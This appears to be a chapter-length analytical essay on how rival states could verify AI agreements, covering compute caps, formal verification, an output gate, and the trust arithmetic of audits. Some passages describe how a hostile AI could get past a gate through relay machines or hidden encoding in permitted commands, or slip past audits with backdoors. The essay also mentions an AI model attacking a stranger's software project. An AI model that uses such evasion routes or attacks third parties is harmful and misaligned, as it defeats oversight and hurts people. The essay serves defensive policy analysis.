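A can check what B's system is able to do by counting chips, tracing cables and reading ordinary software. A promise about what the system will choose to do depends on its neural network, so checking that promise brings back the difficulties of testing. Where B will agree, A should therefore prefer the promise "B's system can't reach our grid" to "B's system won't attack our grid".

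### Keeping AI away from nuclear release

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

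The statement has no definitions, no inspections and no penalty for a breach. Suppose an AI system warns a president of an incoming attack and recommends targets, and the president has six minutes to approve them. A person still makes the decision, but bases it almost entirely on the system's output. Neither country could tell from outside how close the other is to this situation.

A broader promise from November 2026 is just as vague. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions of it from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. One says humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while another covers only a "major military operation". If B's system broke into A's grid without human approval, it would breach the first version, but B could argue that the break-in wasn't a major operation.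 Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The two countries also agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement. She treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and could lower the risk of accidental escalation. The 2024 statement may be useful in the same way. If neither country wants to automate nuclear launches, the statement requires no sacrifice from either and gives officials a rule to cite against anyone who proposes automation. But it does nothing to stop a government that wants to automate launches.

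A checkable version would limit connections: "No AI system has a data link to equipment that can release a nuclear weapon." Inspectors could trace the cables and watch officers operate the equipment by hand. The easiest way to obey only the letter of this promise would be to have an officer copy an AI system's recommendations from one screen to another. A would also learn from the inspection how B's nuclear command works, and therefore how to disable it, so B would probably allow at most a yes-or-no answer through an information barrier.

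The current state of nuclear diplomacy makes this hard to negotiate. New START, which limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that there may be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field.

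### Caps on training and chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that consists largely of things inspectors can count. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this is safe. The United States and China would lead it, and its main limits are as follows:

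| Activity | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | No more than 10^24 arithmetic operations | Monitoring of what declared chips are doing |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | No more than 10^23 operations | The same |
| Any training above 10^22 operations | Only with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site | All the training code and data, and copies of the model on request |
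| Owning chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips only in declared facilities | A register within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days, and inspections |

The limits on training and chips support each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years for 10^24. An undeclared cluster just below the limit is too slow to be much use for a forbidden training run, but 50 such clusters could finish in two weeks if they worked together efficiently. The draft forbids owners from networking small clusters or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. A would still have to find the clusters, using the same mix of inspectors, informants and spies as for any hidden data centre.

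*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physically limiting how declared chips are connected. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. Text could still get in and out, so the chips could run a finished model. But they couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run, because that requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the link without seeing any of B's code.

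B could stay under the cap and still train more capable AI by getting more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, though this is much harder to verify than a number of chips. They expect to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which should be easier because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

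This agreement would do little about A and B's immediate problem, because it wouldn't remove systems that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and anyone can download many of them. B could keep running a system that can break into A's grid, and could improve it by giving it better instructions and tools, which doesn't count as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of finished models would take more invasive measures.

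### Required tests and forbidden outputs

A procedural promise might be that B will not deploy a new version of its system until it has passed the agreed tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test how much frontier models increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. A would want a certificate from a sealed audit, dated before the system's first use, and an attestation that the weights now running are the ones that were audited.

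A required procedure keeps B from gaining by stalling, because a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can take such a refusal as a sign that the state is breaking the rules.

B could still train its system to pass the tests, or argue that the rule doesn't apply. A system that breaks into power grids might run on a single server, so B could truthfully deny deploying it on a large scale. If the rule covered every use, B could call the system a research project for as long as possible.

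A limit on outputs might be that B's system will refuse to help attack A's power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. It said in 2024 that this would probably be feasible for the systems of the time after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The evidence would be test results on the attested model, but A can't test every input. B could also obey the wording of the limit and still have its system attack the gas pipelines that supply A's power stations.

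### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification would replace these tests with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in some range. For neural networks, the usual method tracks ranges instead of single numbers. If an input lies between 0 and 1, the tool works out the lowest and highest value each neuron could reach, layer by layer. If the output's final range contains no forbidden value, the property holds.

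The ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0. A tool that tracks each neuron separately records only that both lie between 0 and 1, so it gives the output a range from −1 to 1. The tool can tighten the range by splitting the problem into cases. But each neuron whose ReLU might or might not output zero can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce up to about 10^15 cases.

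Researchers have ways of avoiding most of these cases. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. A typical problem in this field is to prove that no slight change to one image alters a classifier's answer. The networks are far smaller than a frontier language model, and each proof covers only a small region of possible inputs.

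Even if the tools could handle B's network, proofs about small regions wouldn't help much. There are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 word fragments, and each has about 10 million variations with one fragment changed and about 50 trillion with two changed. A proof that covered all of one prompt's variations would still leave out almost all the other prompts, including most of those that describe a different situation. A would also need a mathematical definition of "helps to attack a power grid", and nobody has one.

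### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs about the software around a network have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such proofs used to take experts years. The project's proofs are a billion lines long, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

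A much smaller program checks each step, so no one has to read the billion lines or trust the AI system that wrote them. This matters between rivals because B's own AI system could write a proof and A could check it on A's computers, preferably with two or more independently written checkers in case one has a bug.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), though, the proofs cover only 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but they don't show that a library does its job. For example, a security filter that never crashes could still let everything through.

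Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof shows only that a model of the software meets a specification, the formal statement of what the software should do. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part is writing the right specification. Keles also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

The compiler, which translates a programmer's code into the instructions a processor runs, can introduce errors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that doesn't rely on the compiler because it is about the instructions themselves. The proof covers the whole run of a program on x86, the processor design in most servers. A and B could therefore prove properties of the exact file B installs.

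### A gate outside the network

These methods could support a promise that B's defensive system can't send commands to A's power grid, whatever the network outputs. B would connect the system to the world through a single cable, which leads to a small separate computer called the gate. For each message it receives, the gate does the following:

1. It tries to read the message as one command from a fixed menu, addressed to one machine. If it can't, it discards the message.
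2. It looks for the machine on a list, D, of approved machines in B's own networks. If the machine isn't there, it discards the message.
3. Otherwise, it writes a new message containing only that command and that address, sends it, and discards the original.

The property to prove is:

for every message x, gate(x) is either nothing or a command from the menu addressed to a machine in D.

Step 3 is the only step in which the gate sends anything, and the gate reaches it only after confirming that the command is on the menu and the machine is in D. The formal proof has to show that the installed program works this way, even if the network sends a malformed message designed to crash the gate or take it over.

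Since x can be any message, the proof covers everything the network might write. It still holds if B's system has a hostile objective, recognises every test or receives the trigger for an undetectable backdoor. A doesn't need to see the weights, and B can retrain the system without a new inspection. Unlike an hourly attestation, the gate also stops a forbidden command before it leaves.

The gate writes a new message because the receiving machine might interpret the original differently from the gate. D lists approved machines because a list of forbidden ones would be out of date as soon as A built a new substation, and would require A to give B the address of everything in its grid. D would also give A a map of B's networks, so inspectors might check D through an information barrier that would confirm only that every machine on the list belongs to B.

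Inspectors would also have to confirm that the gate runs the proven program and that the system has no other cable, radio or removable disk. The gate does so little that it could run on an old, simple chip, which both states could take apart and inspect far more easily than thousands of AI chips.

The easiest way for B to get around the gate while keeping the letter of its promise is to put a machine on the approved list that relays messages to the outside world. The theorem would remain true while the system attacked A through the relay. A could ask for gates on the approved machines too, but each of those has other connections, so the inspection would eventually cover B's whole network.

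The system could also hide information in its choice of permitted commands. With ten commands and 1,000 machines, there are 10,000 possible messages, so each one can carry about 13 bits. Sending out a one-megabyte attack program would take about 600,000 messages, or 250 days if the gate allowed only 100 an hour. But if someone had already placed the program outside, a single prearranged message could start it.

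A fixed menu would suit a system that isolates infected computers or blocks suspicious traffic, but it would severely limit one that has to write new software to repair a flaw. If B added "install this program" to the menu, the proof would still be valid, but it would guarantee very little, because the gate can't determine what the program does.

### Whether narrow promises add up

The strongest argument for narrow promises is that states could start using some of them soon. Inspectors can count chips in declared buildings without learning what a model can do, and they learn nothing about a network from the gate in front of it. A breach is also easier to prove. If inspectors find 40 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, both states can see them, but the states could keep disagreeing about whether a transcript shows a hostile objective. Some narrow promises don't protect secrets, though. Scher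 and colleagues would let inspectors examine all the code and data for medium-sized training runs, and they acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

States can also begin with small promises and add to them. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures because the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist, and they point out that arms control has historically developed in stages.

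The main objection to narrow promises is that a capable system with a hostile objective will look for a route nobody listed. Suppose there are 50 ways to damage A's grid and A's agreements with B close 45 of them. If B's system misbehaved by accident and took one of the 50 routes at random, the agreements would block it 90% of the time. A hostile system would instead search for the five routes still open. If it had an independent 30% chance of finding each one, it would find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the agreements would stop it only about 17% of the time.

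A could concentrate its own defences on the five open routes only if it knew what they were. A more capable system might know of others, such as persuading an engineer at A's power company to install a faulty update. B's gate wouldn't stop this if one of B's officers passed on the system's advice. Each promise can also hold while the system does harm by combining the actions the promises allow. For instance, the system could find a flaw during a permitted test and report it to a permitted machine, where another program exploits it. Adding more promises therefore doesn't gradually prove that the system's objective is safe.

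Scher and colleagues want to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built rather than contain them, so their plan depends heavily on setting the training cap at the right level. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they limit the number of training operations instead. Inspectors could therefore verify compliance with the cap perfectly without knowing whether the cap addresses the danger, which is the question Baker and colleagues leave open.

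A limit that works when the states sign can also stop working later. If training methods kept improving threefold a year despite the restrictions on research, then after three years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that originally took 27 times as many. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change. If either refused, the old cap would return, and inspectors would accurately certify that every state was complying with it even though it no longer kept people safe.

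## Would verifiable AI goals make state intentions knowable?

Even if inspectors confirmed that B obeys a training cap and sends every command through a gate, A would still not know what B wants. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a competition for power and security, think A can never find out. An AI system with a verified objective might be an exception. If it chose the targets of B's cyber operations, A could examine one of B's decision-makers directly, which no state can do with a rival's president.

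### The realist argument

Mearsheimer (2010) argues in *The Gathering Storm* that a state can see and count its rival's weapons but can't check its intentions, which are in the minds of its leaders. Those leaders can easily claim to be peaceful, and leaders have lied to foreign audiences before. Even if a state knew what its rival's leaders wanted today, it couldn't know who would run the rival's foreign policy in ten years. No higher authority would rescue it if it guessed wrong. Mearsheimer concludes that the safest course for any great power is to be much stronger than its rivals. Two states that only want to be safe can therefore end up in a dangerous competition.

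Sebastian Rosato makes a similar case in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they want to keep them secret and have reasons to mislead others. A state that plans to attack may act peaceful so that its victim relaxes, while a peaceful state may act aggressive to deter attackers. Plans also change when new leaders take office, or when current leaders react to a new technology or a shift in the balance of power.

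Rosato doesn't think A could overcome this with indirect evidence. B might buy only defensive weapons, but states at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference couldn't agree on which weapons were defensive. Knowing B's goals wouldn't be enough either, because a state that wants only security may seek it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. In his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato applies the argument to periods that other scholars regard as times of mutual trust, such as the end of the Cold War. He finds that even in those periods the great powers were acutely uncertain about each other and therefore competed for security.

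### The critics

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disagreed with Rosato in *Correspondence*. Two of the respondents, Mark Haas and John Owen, have argued elsewhere that ideology affects which states trust each other. Rosato's answer to such arguments is that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War.

Glaser and Kydd put more weight on costly signals, which are actions that would require a hostile state to sacrifice too much to be worth imitating. For example, B might give up weapons it would need for a war of conquest. Realists object that a signal proves nothing if it sacrifices little, and is too dangerous to send if it sacrifices a lot, since a rival could exploit it. Kydd responds with a model in which peaceful states can always find a signal between these extremes.

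Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with simple payoffs. A peaceful state gets 2 points from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative rival. A hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either kind gets 0 if both defect and −1 if its rival exploits it. The states play twice, and the first round is worth only a fraction α of the second. Suppose each thinks there is a probability t, below one half, that the other is peaceful. Then peaceful states can cooperate in the first round while hostile ones defect, as long as

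2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If α is below this range, a hostile state will also cooperate in the first round so that it can exploit its rival in the second, when more is at stake. If α is above the range, a peaceful state won't risk cooperating. When t is 20%, the first round has to be worth between 40% and about 67% as much as the second. When t is 10%, the range shrinks to 20–25%, but it never disappears.

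Yoder and Haynes then had people play the game in a laboratory. Signals worked best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted. But players still had a lot of doubt after even the best signals, and pairs of peaceful players often competed. Low initial trust also made cooperation much harder. Yoder and Haynes conclude that Mearsheimer's theory doesn't hold for perfectly rational states but may describe how people behave. Their subjects weren't heads of government, so the result is only suggestive.

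The two sides also read the same history differently. Kydd (2000) uses his model to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West, while Rosato counts those years among his cases of lasting uncertainty. In his chapter *Against Optimism*, Rosato also considers whether several weak clues might add up to a reliable one. They can if they are independent. Five such clues, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one, are together 7.6 times as likely, but a state that wants to deceive A could arrange all five.

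Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that deterrence can be a mistake with a state that is merely insecure, because it may make that state more afraid. A would therefore benefit from better evidence about whether B is greedy or insecure, even if A never became certain.

### Knowing B's aims and relying on B's promises

War is expensive, so there is almost always some deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach it, and finds two main reasons. (He also considers disputes over something that can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argues that these are really cases of the second reason.)

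One reason is private information. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made few concessions. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't use this knowledge to get a better deal, because Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast and a detailed explanation would have revealed Japan's plan. Japan needed a way to prove its strength without revealing how it would fight, which is close to the purpose of a sealed audit of an AI system.

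The other reason is commitment. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They know each other's motives perfectly, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the other's promise, so learning more wouldn't help them.

An advantage for whoever attacks first can leave two states with no stable peaceful deal. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, a war would do 0.1 of damage to each, and whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.55 from any peaceful deal, but there is only 1 to share. If the damage were 0.2 each, each would need only 0.45 and an even split would hold. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal, but even a smaller advantage leaves less room for agreement. AI systems that could disable a rival's networks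 before it responded might increase this advantage.

Shifts in power cause a similar problem. If B is growing quickly, it may sincerely promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. A may decide to fight while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that AI makes this the more serious of Fearon's two problems. The first state to build AI far more capable than people might gain so much power that nobody could enforce earlier agreements against it, so its rivals would have reason to attack before then.

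Showing A the objective of B's system helps with the private information problem, but it helps with the commitment problem only if the system also limits what B's leaders can do. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes one such limit, an advanced AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. A would have to verify both that the AI would refuse and that B could not get around the refusal. According to the essay, transparency can also backfire, because a state that learns more about a rival's AI may become more worried and more inclined to attack.

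### What an inspected system would reveal about its owners

If A had B's weights, it could put B's AI system through the same crisis thousands of times, changing one detail at a time and looking at the system's activations. Nobody can do this to a human leader, although such audits might still miss a great deal. *Against Optimism* lists firsthand information about intentions among the things optimists hope for, and a verified system would provide some.

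Verification would cover only the decisions that B has really handed over to AI. B's system might decide within seconds how to respond to an intrusion, while B's leaders decide whether to blockade a port. Rosato's argument is mainly about decisions like the blockade, which states are least likely to delegate. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, which leaves the most important decision to a few people whose intentions, according to Mearsheimer, nobody can check.

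Rosato's distinction between goals and plans also applies to AI. A system that aims only to defend B might work out that the safest way is to disable A's grid first. A would need to know both the system's objective and how it would pursue it in a crisis.

**Misleading signals.** B's leaders would still have reasons to mislead A, but they might have to give up more to do so if B's system were verified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists investment in interpretable AI models and sustained verification of AI systems among the costly signals governments could send. If B's only powerful system won't exploit A's restraint, a hostile B gives up a valuable opportunity by adopting it, while a peaceful B gives up little. Kydd's model depends on this difference. But if B can secretly keep a second system, it gives up almost nothing by adopting the harmless one, and a hostile B will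 do so as readily as a peaceful one.

A peaceful B may not want A to know how peaceful its system is, either. If A learned that the system would never retaliate, A could attack without fear of a response. B would be better off proving that its system never strikes first but responds to attacks, provided A could trust the system to recognise attacks correctly.

A network with fixed weights would partly answer Mearsheimer's point about unknown successors, because it could stay in place when B's leaders left office, as long as their successors couldn't replace or overrule it. If they could, A would know what B's system would do only until B's leaders changed their minds. A delay would still be useful. If B needed at least six months to remove the system, and inspectors would notice as soon as B started, A would have at least six months' warning, which might be enough to restore its defences.

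Fixed weights can also produce new behaviour in new circumstances. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correspondence* that China has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals haven't changed. B's system might likewise leave A alone while B is weak and attack once it judges that B would win. To find out, A would have to convince the system during testing that B is already much stronger.

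A state and its AI may have different goals. Peaceful leaders could own a hostile system because training went wrong, and an inspecting state that discovered the hostility might wrongly blame the leaders. Hostile leaders could own a harmless system because they knew it would be inspected. Suppose, for illustration, that peaceful leaders would end up with a harmless system 90% of the time and hostile leaders 60% of the time. If the inspecting state starts with even odds and a perfect audit finds the system harmless, the probability that the leaders are peaceful rises only to 60% (0.9/1.5). The less a hostile government depends on the inspected system, the less the inspecting state can infer from it.

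### When machines make rivals harder to read

Greater use of AI might leave A knowing less about B than it does now. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which mattered much more than the number of missiles. If an automated system moves B's forces, A may have trouble telling whether B's leaders ordered the move, permitted it or didn't know about it. If a military system attacked A the way Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, the attack could look deliberate.

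A might not forgive B for an accident either. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. Part of the motive is to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

Verification could reduce this confusion by letting A check whether an attack was ordered or resulted from a malfunction, provided A had already inspected B's system and had a trustworthy record of the orders given to it. But states can automate their forces before reliable verification exists, and until then A would be unsure of the aims of B's AI as well as those of B's leaders. Just Security therefore expects diplomacy to require more human involvement as militaries automate their operations.

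### How much trust A needs

As realists argue, state A can't be certain of state B's intentions, but it doesn't need certainty to cooperate. How much trust it needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

Say A gets 4 points if both states hold back, 3 if it exploits a restrained B, 1 if both are hostile and 0 if B exploits it. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A does best when both hold back. It just doesn't know whether B will. If p is the probability that B is trustworthy, meaning that B will hold back, A should do the same when

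4p + 0(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 1(1 − p),

which is true when p is at least 1/2. Now suppose that being exploited would cost A 20 points, because B could cripple its power grid. The 0 becomes −20, and p has to be at least 21/22, or about 95%.

More generally, let G be what A gains by holding back when B is trustworthy, compared with exploiting B. Let L be what A loses by holding back when B isn't, compared with mutual hostility. The threshold is L/(L + G). In the second case, G is 1 and L is 21. Mearsheimer's pessimism amounts to the view that L is enormous, because a state that guesses wrong might not survive. The threshold is then so close to 100% that almost any doubt about B is enough to stop A from holding back.

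An audit can raise p. Suppose A starts with even odds that B's system is good, and its inspectors catch 58% of bad systems, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench. Suppose also that they never accuse a good one. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, all the good ones and 42 of the bad ones would pass. If B's system passes, the probability that it is good is therefore 100/142, or about 70%, which is well above 1/2 but far below 21/22. To reach 21/22, the audit could miss at most one bad system in 21, or about 4.8%.

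All of these figures are illustrative. The 58% comes from behaviours planted in a single model, and the payoffs are made up. Other assumptions would change the result:

- If A began with only 10% trust in B, the miss rate would have to be below about 0.5%.
- If the audit also wrongly accused 20% of good systems, a clean result would raise trust from 50% to about 66% instead of 70%.
- If half of all bad systems had deliberate backdoors that the audit could never find, the overall miss rate would be 71%, and a clean result would raise trust to only about 58%.
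- If the audit were perfect but there was a 10% chance that B's leaders would bypass the system and attack, trust couldn't rise above 90%.

The last case is the most troublesome for A, because better tools for examining neural networks wouldn't help. A can reach the 21/22 threshold only if the combined probability of everything that could go wrong, including a missed objective, a secret second system and a human order, is below 4.5%. B also has to reach its own threshold for A. Even a peaceful B may attack if it fears A, so A can't count on B's restraint until B has enough evidence about A.

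A could also lower the threshold by changing what is at stake.

| Situation | Both hold back | A exploits B | Both hostile | B exploits A | Trust A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B could cripple A's grid | 4 | 3 | 1 | −20 | 95% |
| A has protected most of its grid | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Cooperation is far more valuable | 24 | 3 | 1 | −20 | 50% |
| The alternative is a ruinous war | 4 | 3 | −19 | −20 | 50% |

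With 70% trust, A should hold back in every situation except the second. A mediocre audit combined with better defences could therefore achieve as much as a nearly perfect audit alone. Kydd's advice to start with smaller stakes works similarly, because each successful deal gives A more reason to trust B with the next.

The formula assumes that A prefers mutual restraint to exploiting B. If A would gain more by exploiting B, no amount of trust would make A hold back. A and B would then be in the same position as Fearon's gunslingers and would need something to bind them both, such as systems that cooperate only with each other and that neither government can change.

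### Could AI end great-power rivalry?

*Freeing Thucydides* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, suggests that AI systems could provide this binding force. The title refers to the Thucydides trap, in which a declining power goes to war because it can't trust a rising one to honour its promises later. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris with the idea that AI could end such traps.

It predicts one of two outcomes if AI becomes as capable as people in general. One state may outgrow all the others. If none does and nobody knows who would win a continued competition, states would do better to let AI systems negotiate a settlement. Each state would give up its military power in return for the best terms it could get, and an AI in control of the weapons would enforce the rules. Either way, a single authority would hold military power and could keep it indefinitely. States have created enforcers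 above themselves before, as when the American states formed a federal government, but rival great powers have never had one they could all trust.

The essay acknowledges most of the difficulties with verification, including that each method must itself be verified, but argues that agreement requires "only enough" verification. If the settlement is much better than the alternative, states may accept some doubt and small losses. The last two rows of the table support this. When cooperation is worth much more or the alternative is a ruinous war, 50% trust is enough even though B could still cripple A's grid.

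One of the essay's proposals is for rivals to hold a system's weights jointly. If neither could alter or replace the system alone, the settlement would address changes of leadership as well as hidden aims. But this would work only if neither state kept another powerful system, and A can't easily rule out that its rival has one.

*Freeing Thucydides* also predicts that leaders will trust these systems because AI will already be running much of their militaries and economies. That seems plausible for a leader's own AI, but it doesn't explain why A's leaders should trust B's AI. Even if A's own system recommended a deal, A would have to know that the system was loyal to A. A successful settlement could also be very bad for everyone else. As the essay points out, if AI systems are loyal to the leaders of the major powers and not to their countries, those leaders could divide the world among themselves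 and make the arrangement permanent.

A commenter on the essay objects that as the stakes rise, states may find the risk of losing intolerable and go to war before they reach an agreement. The commenter asks whether AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that someone takes everything. The essay mentions pre-emptive war and the possibility that one state gains a decisive advantage in the meantime, but it mostly treats these dangers as reasons to negotiate.

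Higher stakes can raise or lower the level of trust A needs to accept an agreement. If all the payoffs become ten times as large, this threshold stays the same. It falls if the fear of war grows fastest, making an agreement easier, and rises if the loss from being exploited grows fastest. With a loss of 200 points instead of 20, A would need 99.5% trust, and a first strike might look safer than relying on an audit.

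The timing currently favours the commenter, because AI systems can already break into networks on their own, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a usable prototype for verifying training is still years away. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that agreements could begin small and expand, perhaps very quickly. Rivals could start now with promises that are easy to check, but a settlement that puts an AI in charge of their weapons would have to wait for much better verification.
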